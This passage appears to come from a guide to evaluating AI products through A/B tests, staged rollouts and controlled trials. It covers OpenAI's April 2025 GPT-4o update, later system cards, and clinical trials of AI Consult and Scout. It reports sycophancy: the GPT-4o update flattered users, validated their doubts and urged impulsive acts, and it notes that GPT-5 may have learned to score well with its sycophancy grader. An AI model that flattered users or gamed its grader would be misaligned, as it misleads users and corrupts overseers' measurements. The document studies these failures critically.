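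They then decide what to randomise, usually the user. The shop's software combines each customer's account number with the name of the experiment, scrambles the result into a number from 0 to 99, and gives the candidate to everyone with a number below 50. A returning customer gets the same version.

Randomising each conversation separately would give the test more units than randomising each user. But a customer who got a wrong answer from one version on Monday might reach the other on Tuesday, and Tuesday's result would depend on both. Such a test also can't measure effects that build up over weeks, such as dependence on the assistant. Randomising whole organisations makes sense when colleagues share prompts and edit the same documents. This reduces precision, because colleagues' results tend to be similar. With 200 firms of 50 people and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' results,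 10,000 users give about as much information as 2,900 unrelated ones.

If the shop randomises customers, the analysis should group each customer's conversations, just as it groups related test cases offline.

Before the test starts, the team also fixes one main metric and a few guardrail metrics, each with its margin. The main metric should come from refund and order records, since a polite goodbye in the chat is weak evidence that the customer's problem was solved. The guardrails might be dangerous advice, refunds paid in error and the wait for a human agent. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* lists others that software can compute from ordinary logs, such as the time until the first word appears and the share of replies that the content filter blocks. A fall in that share may mean that the candidate writes fewer unsafe replies, or that it writes them in a form the filter misses, so the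 shop should also grade a random sample of replies from both groups.

In a few days, the shop could reach the about 9,300 customers it needs per group. It should still run the test for two full weeks, because weekend customers differ from weekday ones, and then wait until the last customers have had their 14 days.

After the test, the team should first check how many customers were recorded in each group. If the shop planned equal groups and finds 9,520 customers on the current version and 9,080 on the candidate, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 800 tests. Perhaps the candidate is slow, and impatient customers close the window before the software records them. Leaving them out would make the candidate look better than it is, so the team should find the fault before it looks at any other result.

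The team then compares everyone assigned to the candidate with everyone assigned to the current version, including people who gave up halfway. Suppose each group has 10,000 customers, and 60% of each group succeed in getting what they are owed. In the candidate's group, 1,000 people abandon the assistant, and only 200 of them succeed. Excluding those 1,000 because they barely used the assistant would raise the candidate's success rate to 64.4%, making it look better than the current version even though both groups did equally well.

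A new feature has no current version to compare against, so the test compares a group that has the feature with one that does not. Microsoft calls this a 0-1 experiment. Microsoft recommends first running a "dark mode" test, in which the product loads the feature without showing it to anyone, to check whether it is fast and reliable enough. Later changes to the feature go through shadow experiments and then ordinary A/B tests.

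### Staged rollout

A staged rollout is meant to limit damage. The company gives the candidate to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then half, then everyone, and stops if something goes wrong. These users need not be chosen at random, and the first stage may be employees, volunteers or one small country. A company that only watches its overall error rates during the rollout is comparing this week with last week, not randomly assigned groups of users over the same period.

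The two can work together if the software picks the users at random at each stage. Even then, pooling results from the stages can mislead. Suppose the versions are equally good and the shop has 10,000 customers a week. In the first week, 10% get the candidate, and both versions succeed with 70% of customers. In the second week, after Christmas, half get the candidate, the cases are harder, and both versions succeed with 50%. Over the two weeks, the candidate succeeds with 53% of its customers and the current version with 63%, because most of the candidate's customers came in the harder week. The shop has to compare the versions within each week and then combine the differences.

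### Memory, novelty and shared queues

Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. If the current version reads a note that the candidate wrote earlier, the note can affect its replies, and the measured difference between the versions will probably shrink. Randomly assigning each user to one version prevents this during the test, but the notes remain afterwards. The company can also learn little from a short test about how the candidate behaves after months of accumulated notes.

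Novelty distorts results in the other direction. People try a new feature because it is new, and then stop. If the gain is four points in the first week, two in the second and zero in the third, the average is two points even though the benefit has already gone. To detect this, Microsoft recommends tracking whether users return to the feature. It also helps to plot the effect by the number of days since each user first saw the candidate, and to leave a small random group on the old version after release. Slow harms, such as dependence, instead look smallest at the start.

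Users can also affect one another. Suppose the candidate sends more customers to the shop's human agents. Both groups share a queue, so the wait grows equally for both and the test shows no difference in waiting time. After full release, the candidate would send twice as many customers to the queue, and the wait would grow again. The shop could avoid this by switching everyone between versions in randomly chosen blocks of time, or by giving each group its own agents.

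### Repeated looks at the data

A team with a live dashboard will check the results before the test ends, which raises the chance of a false positive if the team stops at the first significant result. When the two versions are identical, an ordinary 5% test run once, at the end, has a 5% chance of a false positive. With five looks at equal intervals, the chance is 14%, and with ten it is 19%. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the estimated effect, because a test is more likely to stop when random variation has made the difference look large.

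Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each one. For five planned looks, the Pocock rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires the difference to exceed 4.6 standard errors at the first look, but only 2.04 at the last. That is close to the usual 1.96, so the final analysis loses little power.

For safety the shop would rather check after every conversation, and a running likelihood ratio lets it do so. Suppose the current version gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations and the shop wants to stop the test if the candidate does so twice as often. It starts with the number 1, doubles it after each dangerous reply, and multiplies it by

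(1 − 0.0002)/(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.9999

after each harmless one. It stops if the number ever reaches 20. If the candidate is no more dangerous than the current version, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. Five dangerous replies in the first 4,700 conversations would be enough to stop. If the rate has really doubled, the shop can expect to stop after roughly 80,000 conversations. The method assumes that the shop knows the old rate, which it may not.

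The shop can therefore check for harm continuously but for benefit only on the planned date. Stopping early protects customers if the change is harmful, but mostly just shortens the team's wait if it is beneficial.

### What a small rollout misses

A comparison of two groups needs more data than this, because the shop has to estimate both rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 dangerous replies in 10,000 conversations, the standard formula gives

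7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002)/0.0001² ≈ 235,000 conversations per arm.

With 10,000 conversations a day split equally, that takes 47 days. If only 1% of customers get the candidate, it takes more than four years, even with everyone else as the comparison group. In a two-week rollout to 1%, the candidate would handle about 1,400 conversations. Even if the rate of dangerous advice had doubled, there is a 76% chance that none of those conversations would contain any.

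Grading errors greatly increase the number of conversations a test needs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting rare conversations to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the shop's grader catches 90% of dangerous replies but also flags one harmless reply in 1,000. The doubling in dangerous replies then appears as a rise of about 8%, from 10.9 to 11.8 flagged replies in 10,000, and the test needs 2.2 million conversations per arm. Having people check the flagged replies would remove most of the false alarms and reduce the number of conversations needed.

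### Approval and engagement

Clicks, ratings and return visits are hard to interpret, though companies are tempted to use them as the main metric because they arrive quickly and in large numbers. In Microsoft's list, a user who writes again to learn more has accepted the reply, while one who rewords the same question probably did not get what she needed. A customer who has to write four times to get her refund looks more engaged than one who gets it at once. Microsoft also warns that few people give a thumbs up or thumbs down, and that those who do are not typical users.

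People may also like replies that are bad for them. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of how 11 models responded to personal dilemmas. The models took the user's side 49% more often than people did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering replies and became more convinced they were right. The flattering version would have won an A/B test that measured preference.

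Heavy use is also an unreliable sign of benefit. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but a company that counts every extra hour of use as a success would miss the problem either way.

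### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made this mistake on a large scale. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users too readily. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

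OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to a model's training separately, then combine them and test the result. In the last part of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

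At the time, OpenAI checked candidate models in several ways. Offline tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, mainly to track progress. Experienced staff spent hours talking to each candidate in what they called "vibe checks". After the safety tests, a small number of users received the candidate in an A/B test that recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

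The offline results were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with colleagues at the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that several candidate models reached the A/B test. The winner, known inside the company as HH, was the one whose replies users preferred and that they returned to more often each day. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had used users' approval both to help train the model and to judge it. The A/B test was therefore likely to confirm whatever the training had done to please people.

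Some of the expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. According to OpenAI, they worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the quantitative results and launched the model.

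The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and complaints that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A one-day rollout gives almost no protection against a problem that takes three days to recognise. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

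Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model. That is fair, but a company that cancelled a release every time a tester felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI could have followed up on the unease by grading replies for sycophancy, since the A/B test had produced, or could easily have produced, thousands of replies from both versions. If 10% of the old model's replies were sycophantic and 15% of the new one's, grading about 680 from each would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI missed the sycophancy because it had no metric for it. The behaviour was common enough for users to notice within a weekend, unlike dangerous advice, which is hard to find because it is rare.

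The rollback did not solve everything either. It restored GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly called too sycophantic, but that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test against a version that already flatters people measures only how much more the candidate flatters them.

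OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and poor personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its offline and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, introduce an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

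### What OpenAI has published since

Outsiders can check some of these promises. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy test on stored messages, in which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI lacked this kind of measurement in April. The card gives no confidence intervals or group sizes. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training, so the model may have learned partly to score well with the grader.

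OpenAI then examined emotional reliance, which it defines as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed such signs, and it added the subject to its standard tests for new releases. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automatic grader found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, against 50% for the August version. Clinicians who read replies to such conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones than from GPT-4o. This is a much smaller improvement, though measured against a different baseline, and pairs of clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive subjects. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI's post raises more questions than it answers. Counting flawed replies does not measure how they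 affected the people who received them.

For later releases, both offline and A/B tests covered emotional reliance and self-harm. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes that August's updates. Every model in the table later became part of ChatGPT.

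| Model | Offline tests, compared with its predecessor | A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Slightly worse on emotional reliance and mental health | Emotional reliance worse, mental health better, both with low confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Worse on self-harm | No increase observed in undesirable replies on self-harm |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Worse on emotional reliance, but not significantly | No increase observed |
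| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Significantly worse on self-harm | No increase observed |

The strength of "no increase observed" as evidence depends on the size of the test. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.1 document that its A/B tests are relatively small and that measurements of such rare events have "wide error bars". For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of unsafe replies in simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI had estimated that 0.05% of real messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. If the simulated failure rates applied to all of those messages, unsafe replies would rise from about 1.7 to 5 in 100,000, and detecting the change would take about 480,000 messages per arm. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the real change was probably smaller and harder to detect. ChatGPT has enough traffic for such a test, but OpenAI does not give the size of the one it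 ran. It says that it will keep investigating why the simulated and live tests disagree.

None of the four documents includes a sycophancy score in its safety results. OpenAI may still run the test privately, but outsiders can no longer track this score, which mattered most in April 2025. They also cannot tell what would block a launch, since OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant despite a possible regression on emotional reliance that had appeared both in offline tests and in the A/B test. The model still did better than the GPT-5 model from August.

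On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in a safety document that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of its measures. The score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental health situations, fell from 51.7 to 48.7. With a standard error of about one point for each version, chance alone would produce a gap of that size less than once in 30 tries. OpenAI's release note contained no comparative results on flattery, so the company reported what the update had made worse without showing how much it had reduced flattery.

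Published A/B tests of chatbots that quantify both benefit and harm are hard to find. OpenAI's documents describe what the tests showed about safety but not how much users benefited. The closest evidence concerns safety summaries, a ChatGPT feature for recognising danger that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI found that everyday replies with and without them were broadly comparable and that users had no meaningful preference, but this came from internal testing and the company gave no margin.

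Outside researchers can at least test the finished models. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions a study from City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce that found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs. These results suggest that the models have improved, whether or not the process has. The commercial pressure remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

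### Consent and the checks that come first

People in an A/B test usually don't know they are in one. Companies rely on their terms of service for consent, and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o test does not mention telling the users who tried the new model. The case for this practice is that companies change their products anyway. A test exposes fewer people than an untested release to everyone, and telling users they have a new version would change how they behave.

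That argument works for the wording of a greeting, but it is much weaker when a company has a specific reason to think the candidate may hurt someone, or when the users include children or people in distress, who cannot weigh a risk they have not heard of. Tom's Guide reports that Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it concealed features that made ChatGPT extraordinarily obliging in order to keep people, including minors, on the platform as long as possible. An opt-in phase such as OpenAI's "alpha" respects users' choices better, but volunteers are probably more enthusiastic and experienced than other users. The company would therefore still need a randomised comparison, which it could run among the volunteers.

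Consent does not make a dangerous candidate acceptable, so the safety checks should come before anyone receives a reply from it. At the shop, the candidate would have to stay within the harm margins on stored cases, give no dangerous advice on the stress tests, and go through a replay of recent conversations with its tools simulated. The filters should be on, refunds above a set amount should need a person's approval, and the engineers should have practised the rollback. They should also have written down who can stop the test and after how many dangerous replies.

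In 2025, OpenAI described the same order, with safety checks before the A/B test. If it followed that order in 2026, it gave live users versions of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol that had already done worse on self-harm in offline tests, then took reassurance from observing no increase. An A/B test can reveal harm that earlier tests missed, but a small one cannot show that a version that failed those tests is safe.

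## How to design a controlled trial of people working with an AI system

Participants in a controlled trial agree to take part, and researchers then track what happens to them. A trial is slower and more expensive than an A/B test, but it can measure outcomes that a company's logs rarely contain, such as whether a patient recovered. It also suits systems that advise professionals, because the advice only helps if the professional uses it.

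*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the first trials to measure whether generative AI improves outcomes for patients. It took place in 2025 in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and no medical degree, see most of the patients there. About half of the officers in the trial worked with AI Consult, a tool that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background. Each time an officer finished a section of the patient's electronic record, the software sent the record to the model without the patient's name, and the model returned a colour. Green meant no concern, yellow meant there was advice the officer could open or ignore, and red opened a warning the officer had to acknowledge before continuing.

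NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until the tool displayed a yellow box with a prompt to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case can show that the tool sometimes helps, but researchers need a comparison to learn how often it helps and how often it misleads.

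### What to compare the system with

The officers in the control group used the same electronic record with AI Consult switched off. A comparison with usual care can show whether a clinic should have the tool at all, but testing whether a candidate version is better than the current one requires an AI tool in both groups. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had physicians try two rival products that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. One saved more time and left the physicians more satisfied.

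Usual care also includes whatever help people already have. Penda audits its officers' work and gives them feedback, which leaves less for a tool to improve. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers had used an earlier version of AI Consult in about 60% of visits, so some control officers had probably learned from the tool before the trial began. If so, the trial measured the benefit of keeping AI Consult, which may be smaller than the benefit of introducing it.

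### Whom to randomise

Agweyu and colleagues ran a cluster-randomised trial, in which a statistician randomly assigned 103 officers, 52 to the tool and 51 to the control group. Each patient belonged to the same group as the officer who treated her. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had the tool for only some patients could have applied what she learned from its warnings to the others, making the two groups more alike.

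Randomising whole clinics would also have stopped officers in the same building from passing tips between groups. But with only eight clinics in each group, one or two unusual clinics could have decided the result.

Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, because some officers are more skilled and some see sicker patients. The within-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if patients of the same officer are no more alike than other patients, and 1 if all of an officer's patients have the same result. With m patients per officer, a cluster-randomised trial needs more patients than a trial that randomises individuals, by a factor called the design effect:

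1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies that

ρ = (1.5 − 1)/(90 − 1) ≈ 0.006.

Even this tiny correlation makes 9,000 patients worth only 6,000 independent ones.

The researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. For independent patients, the standard formula gives

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099)/0.01² ≈ 2,320 patients per group.

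Multiplying by 1.5 and allowing for the loss of 10% of patients raises this to about 3,860 per group, or 7,700 in all. The researchers set a target of 9,000, which left some room for error.

Recruiting more officers improves the precision of such a trial more than recruiting more patients per officer. With ten times as many patients for the same 100 officers, the trial would be as precise as one with about 14,900 independent patients, and adding even more patients could not raise that number above 17,800. With ten times as many officers and 90 patients each, it would be as precise as one with 60,000 independent patients. These figures assume that all officers see the same number of patients. If the numbers vary with a standard deviation of half the mean, the design effect rises from 1.5 to about 1.6.

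Halving the number of failures was an ambitious target for a tool that only gives advice. Suppose better decisions could prevent 70% of failures, the tool spots the mistake in 80% of those cases, and officers act on 60% of the warnings. Failures then fall by

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 34%,

and a trial of the planned size would have only about an even chance of detecting the improvement.

### Blinding and the primary outcome

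The officers knew whether they had the tool, since they had to use it. Their patients did not know, and neither did the research assistants who phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. All patients had heard during consent that an AI tool would assist clinicians, so neither group had more reason to expect better care.

Six family physicians from outside the trial team judged whether each reported problem counted as a treatment failure, without knowing which group the patient was in. Two of them assessed each case separately, and a third decided if they disagreed. Their independence matters because some of the trial's authors had an interest in the result. Two authors held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given the clinics computing credits and technical advice, although it had no role in the study's design or analysis.

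Blinding was probably weaker when the physicians rated the officers' notes, because the software let officers copy parts of the model's advice into the record, and a physician might recognise the model's style.

The primary outcome is the one result researchers choose in advance to judge whether the intervention worked. Agweyu and colleagues chose treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the sponsor's summary of the trial plan, appeared in March, a month before the first patient enrolled. It already lists return visits for unresolved problems, emergency care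 and phone calls on days 3 and 14.

Choosing the outcome in advance prevents researchers from picking the most flattering result afterwards. The trial also measured prescribing, patient satisfaction and the care of several diseases, without correcting for the number of statistical tests. The tool appeared to do harm on one of these measures, because officers who had it identified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (p = 0.023). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had already identified some of those patients as diabetic. With so many measures, the difference could also be due to chance.

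### Analysis by assignment

As in an A/B test, researchers should analyse patients in the group they were randomly assigned to. In this trial, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult, and the researchers recorded 45 violations as a result. Moving the affected patients to the other group would have undone the randomisation. Leaving them in the control group makes the tool's measured effect slightly smaller, but 45 patients are only about 1% of that group.

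Agweyu and colleagues call their main analysis "intention to treat", which usually means analysis by assignment, but they left some patients out. They excluded 306 who had seen officers from both groups and 254 who had seen several officers from the same group. This could bias the result if the tool made officers more likely to ask a colleague for help. The 254 were split almost evenly, 130 with the tool and 124 without, so excluding them probably made little difference. A future trial could avoid the problem by assigning each patient to the group of the first officer they see.

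The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, so those patients' outcomes are unknown. This gap is larger than chance would usually produce. But even if a tenth of the lost patients had treatment failures, that would add only about six failures to the AI group and three to the control group.

### Safety monitoring and the version under test

A trial that may expose patients to bad advice needs overseers who can stop it and do not benefit from its success. In the Kenyan trial, an independent data and safety monitoring board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The researchers had to report every death or other serious event to the board within 48 hours. They set no formal rule for stopping early if the tool proved effective, because the tool only advised clinicians.

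The researchers also reported the configuration they tested, including the full prompt. AI Consult 2.0 ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1 with a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. They describe the model as the "May 2025 release", but the first patients enrolled on 22 April. Either the label is wrong or the model changed after the trial started.

A provider may withdraw or update a model during a trial, so researchers should decide beforehand how to handle this. They can freeze the version, which makes the result easier to interpret, or allow updates and log the date of each one, in which case the trial estimates the effect of the tool as its makers maintain it.

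### The results

AI Consult did not significantly reduce treatment failures or serious events.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The odds of failure are the number of patients who failed divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio below 1 favours the tool. The raw ratio is about 1.08, which slightly favours the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, it is 0.77, which favours the tool.

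The two estimates can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 in the AI group and 585 in the control group. Suppose, using invented failure rates, that Zimmerman has sicker patients and the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both clinics.

| Clinic | Failure rate with the tool | Failure rate without |
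|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 3% of 1,088 patients | 4% of 401 patients |
| Pipeline | 0.75% of 90 patients | 1% of 585 patients |
| Both together | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The tool looks harmful in the combined figures only because most of the patients in its group came from the clinic where failures were common. The adjusted analysis largely removes this distortion by estimating a separate baseline for each clinic. It also estimates one for each officer, so a few busy officers with unusual results have less influence on its estimate than on the raw rates.

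The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, provided that researchers choose the method of adjustment before they see the results. Good design can reduce the need for adjustment. The statistician randomly assigned officers in blocks of four, six or eight, but Agweyu and colleagues do not mention doing this separately within each clinic. Separate assignment would have given each clinic a similar number of officers in both groups, though not necessarily a similar number of patients.

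Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. Their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these 14 results are weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted reduction in the odds of failure, and a listener would not guess from it that the AI group had more failures than the control group. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible.

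Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than they had anticipated. But the control group's failure rate was 2.0%, as planned, and it was the tool's effect that was smaller than they had planned for. If the tool really reduces the odds of failure by 23%, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, assuming the same design effect.

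The officers' notes did improve. Physicians rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes in a sample of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating on each were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

### Whether the tool was safe

Agweyu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the lack of observed differences in their trial as evidence that the two groups were equally safe, since the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and had no non-inferiority plan. Yet the summary earlier in their article states that AI assistance "was safe", and the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, opens with the same claim.

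The evidence is stronger for some harms than for others. For treatment failure, the adjusted result makes an increase of more than about one per 1,000 patients unlikely. If the researchers had set a margin of five per 1,000 in advance, the tool would have met it.

The evidence on death and hospital admission is much weaker. The confidence interval runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. A trial would need about 55,000 patients per group, even without clustering, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 0.4% to 0.3%. This agrees with Agweyu and colleagues' estimate of more than 100,000 in total. After two independent academics calculated what adding serious events as a primary outcome would require, the researchers decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

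The researchers recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. With about 4,700 patients in the AI group, the rule of three puts the upper limit for serious events caused by the tool at about one in 1,600 patients. At Penda's more than 1,000 visits a day, that could still mean four or five a week. The limit also assumes that reviewers would recognise any harm the tool had caused, but they may not be able to tell whether an officer missed a diagnosis because a green light had reassured her.

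The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, for whom a wrong or slow answer could be most dangerous. The result therefore provides little evidence about using the tool with them.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31 cases and as unsafe and inappropriate in 11, a total of 4.2%. They did not review green lights in the same way, so this figure does not measure how often the tool failed to warn of a dangerous plan. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The physicians judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, which suggests that officers often did not change what they did after a good warning.

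### Two earlier safety checks

Before the trial, Penda audited the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team scored the advice in 100 randomly selected cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess one. It found no unsafe advice in the other 99 cases, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

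A larger study of the same version, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026), gave a less favourable result. Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major safety concern. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

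Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two reviews. If 7.8% of the advice in the audit had been harmful, the probability of finding none in a sample of 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000. Penda's quality team may have been more lenient towards its own company's tool. The larger study also covered only the longest type of reply, which ran to several paragraphs and left more room for mistakes.

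The higher figure is also uncertain. One physician accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a later audit found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. In most of them, the model had endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes rather than proposing a new one. Such a review should have several people rate each case, include raters from outside the company, and report how much the raters disagree.

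The study also found that 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) ended up in the final notes, at least in part. By contrast, officers reduced the risk in only 22% of the visits where their own first notes had raised a safety concern. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on good advice. But much of this difference may arise because an officer can "follow" advice that endorses her mistake by doing nothing, while she has to change her mind to follow good advice.

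The physicians had safety concerns about the officers' first notes in 37% of visits, far more often than about the model's advice. Counting harmful replies therefore isn't enough to tell whether the tool makes care more dangerous overall. The trial could address that question because it had a control group, but it tested a different version of the tool and was too small to determine the effect on rare harms.

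### Crossover trials

In a crossover trial, every participant works both with the system and without it, in random order. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) used this design at Duke Health, an American hospital system. Scout searches a patient's records and writes an answer with links to its sources. Twenty staff members each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the ordinary records system. They worked on real patients' charts, but nobody's care depended on the answers.

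The main advantage is that fast and slow workers no longer have to balance out between groups. Let σ_u be the standard deviation of people's usual speed, and σ_e the standard deviation of one person's times from case to case. If N people do ten cases each, the variance of the estimated effect is

0.4σ_e²/N

in a crossover trial, and

(4σ_u² + 0.4σ_e²)/N

if half the people do all ten cases with the tool and half do all ten without. When σ_u and σ_e are equal, as in the middle of the range that Gao and colleagues considered when planning, the second design needs 11 times as many people. The researchers would have had to recruit 220 staff instead of 20.

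With Scout, the average time per case fell from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes, a reduction of 38%. Senior physicians scored the answers from 0 to 10 without knowing which came from Scout. Gao and colleagues had set a non-inferiority margin of half a point. The differences in favour of Scout were 0.20 for accuracy (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61), 0.84 for completeness (0.44 to 1.24) and 0.05 for relevance (−0.33 to 0.43). All three intervals lie above −0.5, so Scout was non-inferior on each measure.

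Such a margin is suitable for general quality but less so for serious errors, because a drop from 10 to 0 in one case out of 20 lowers the average by half a point. Even the accuracy result, with its lower limit of −0.20, is compatible with one such drop in every 50 cases if the other 49 are unaffected. Each set of cases also had only one judge, the physician who had chosen them. The statistical model allowed for differences in participants' usual speed but not in how much Scout helped them, so the intervals may be too narrow for predicting how much it would help other staff.

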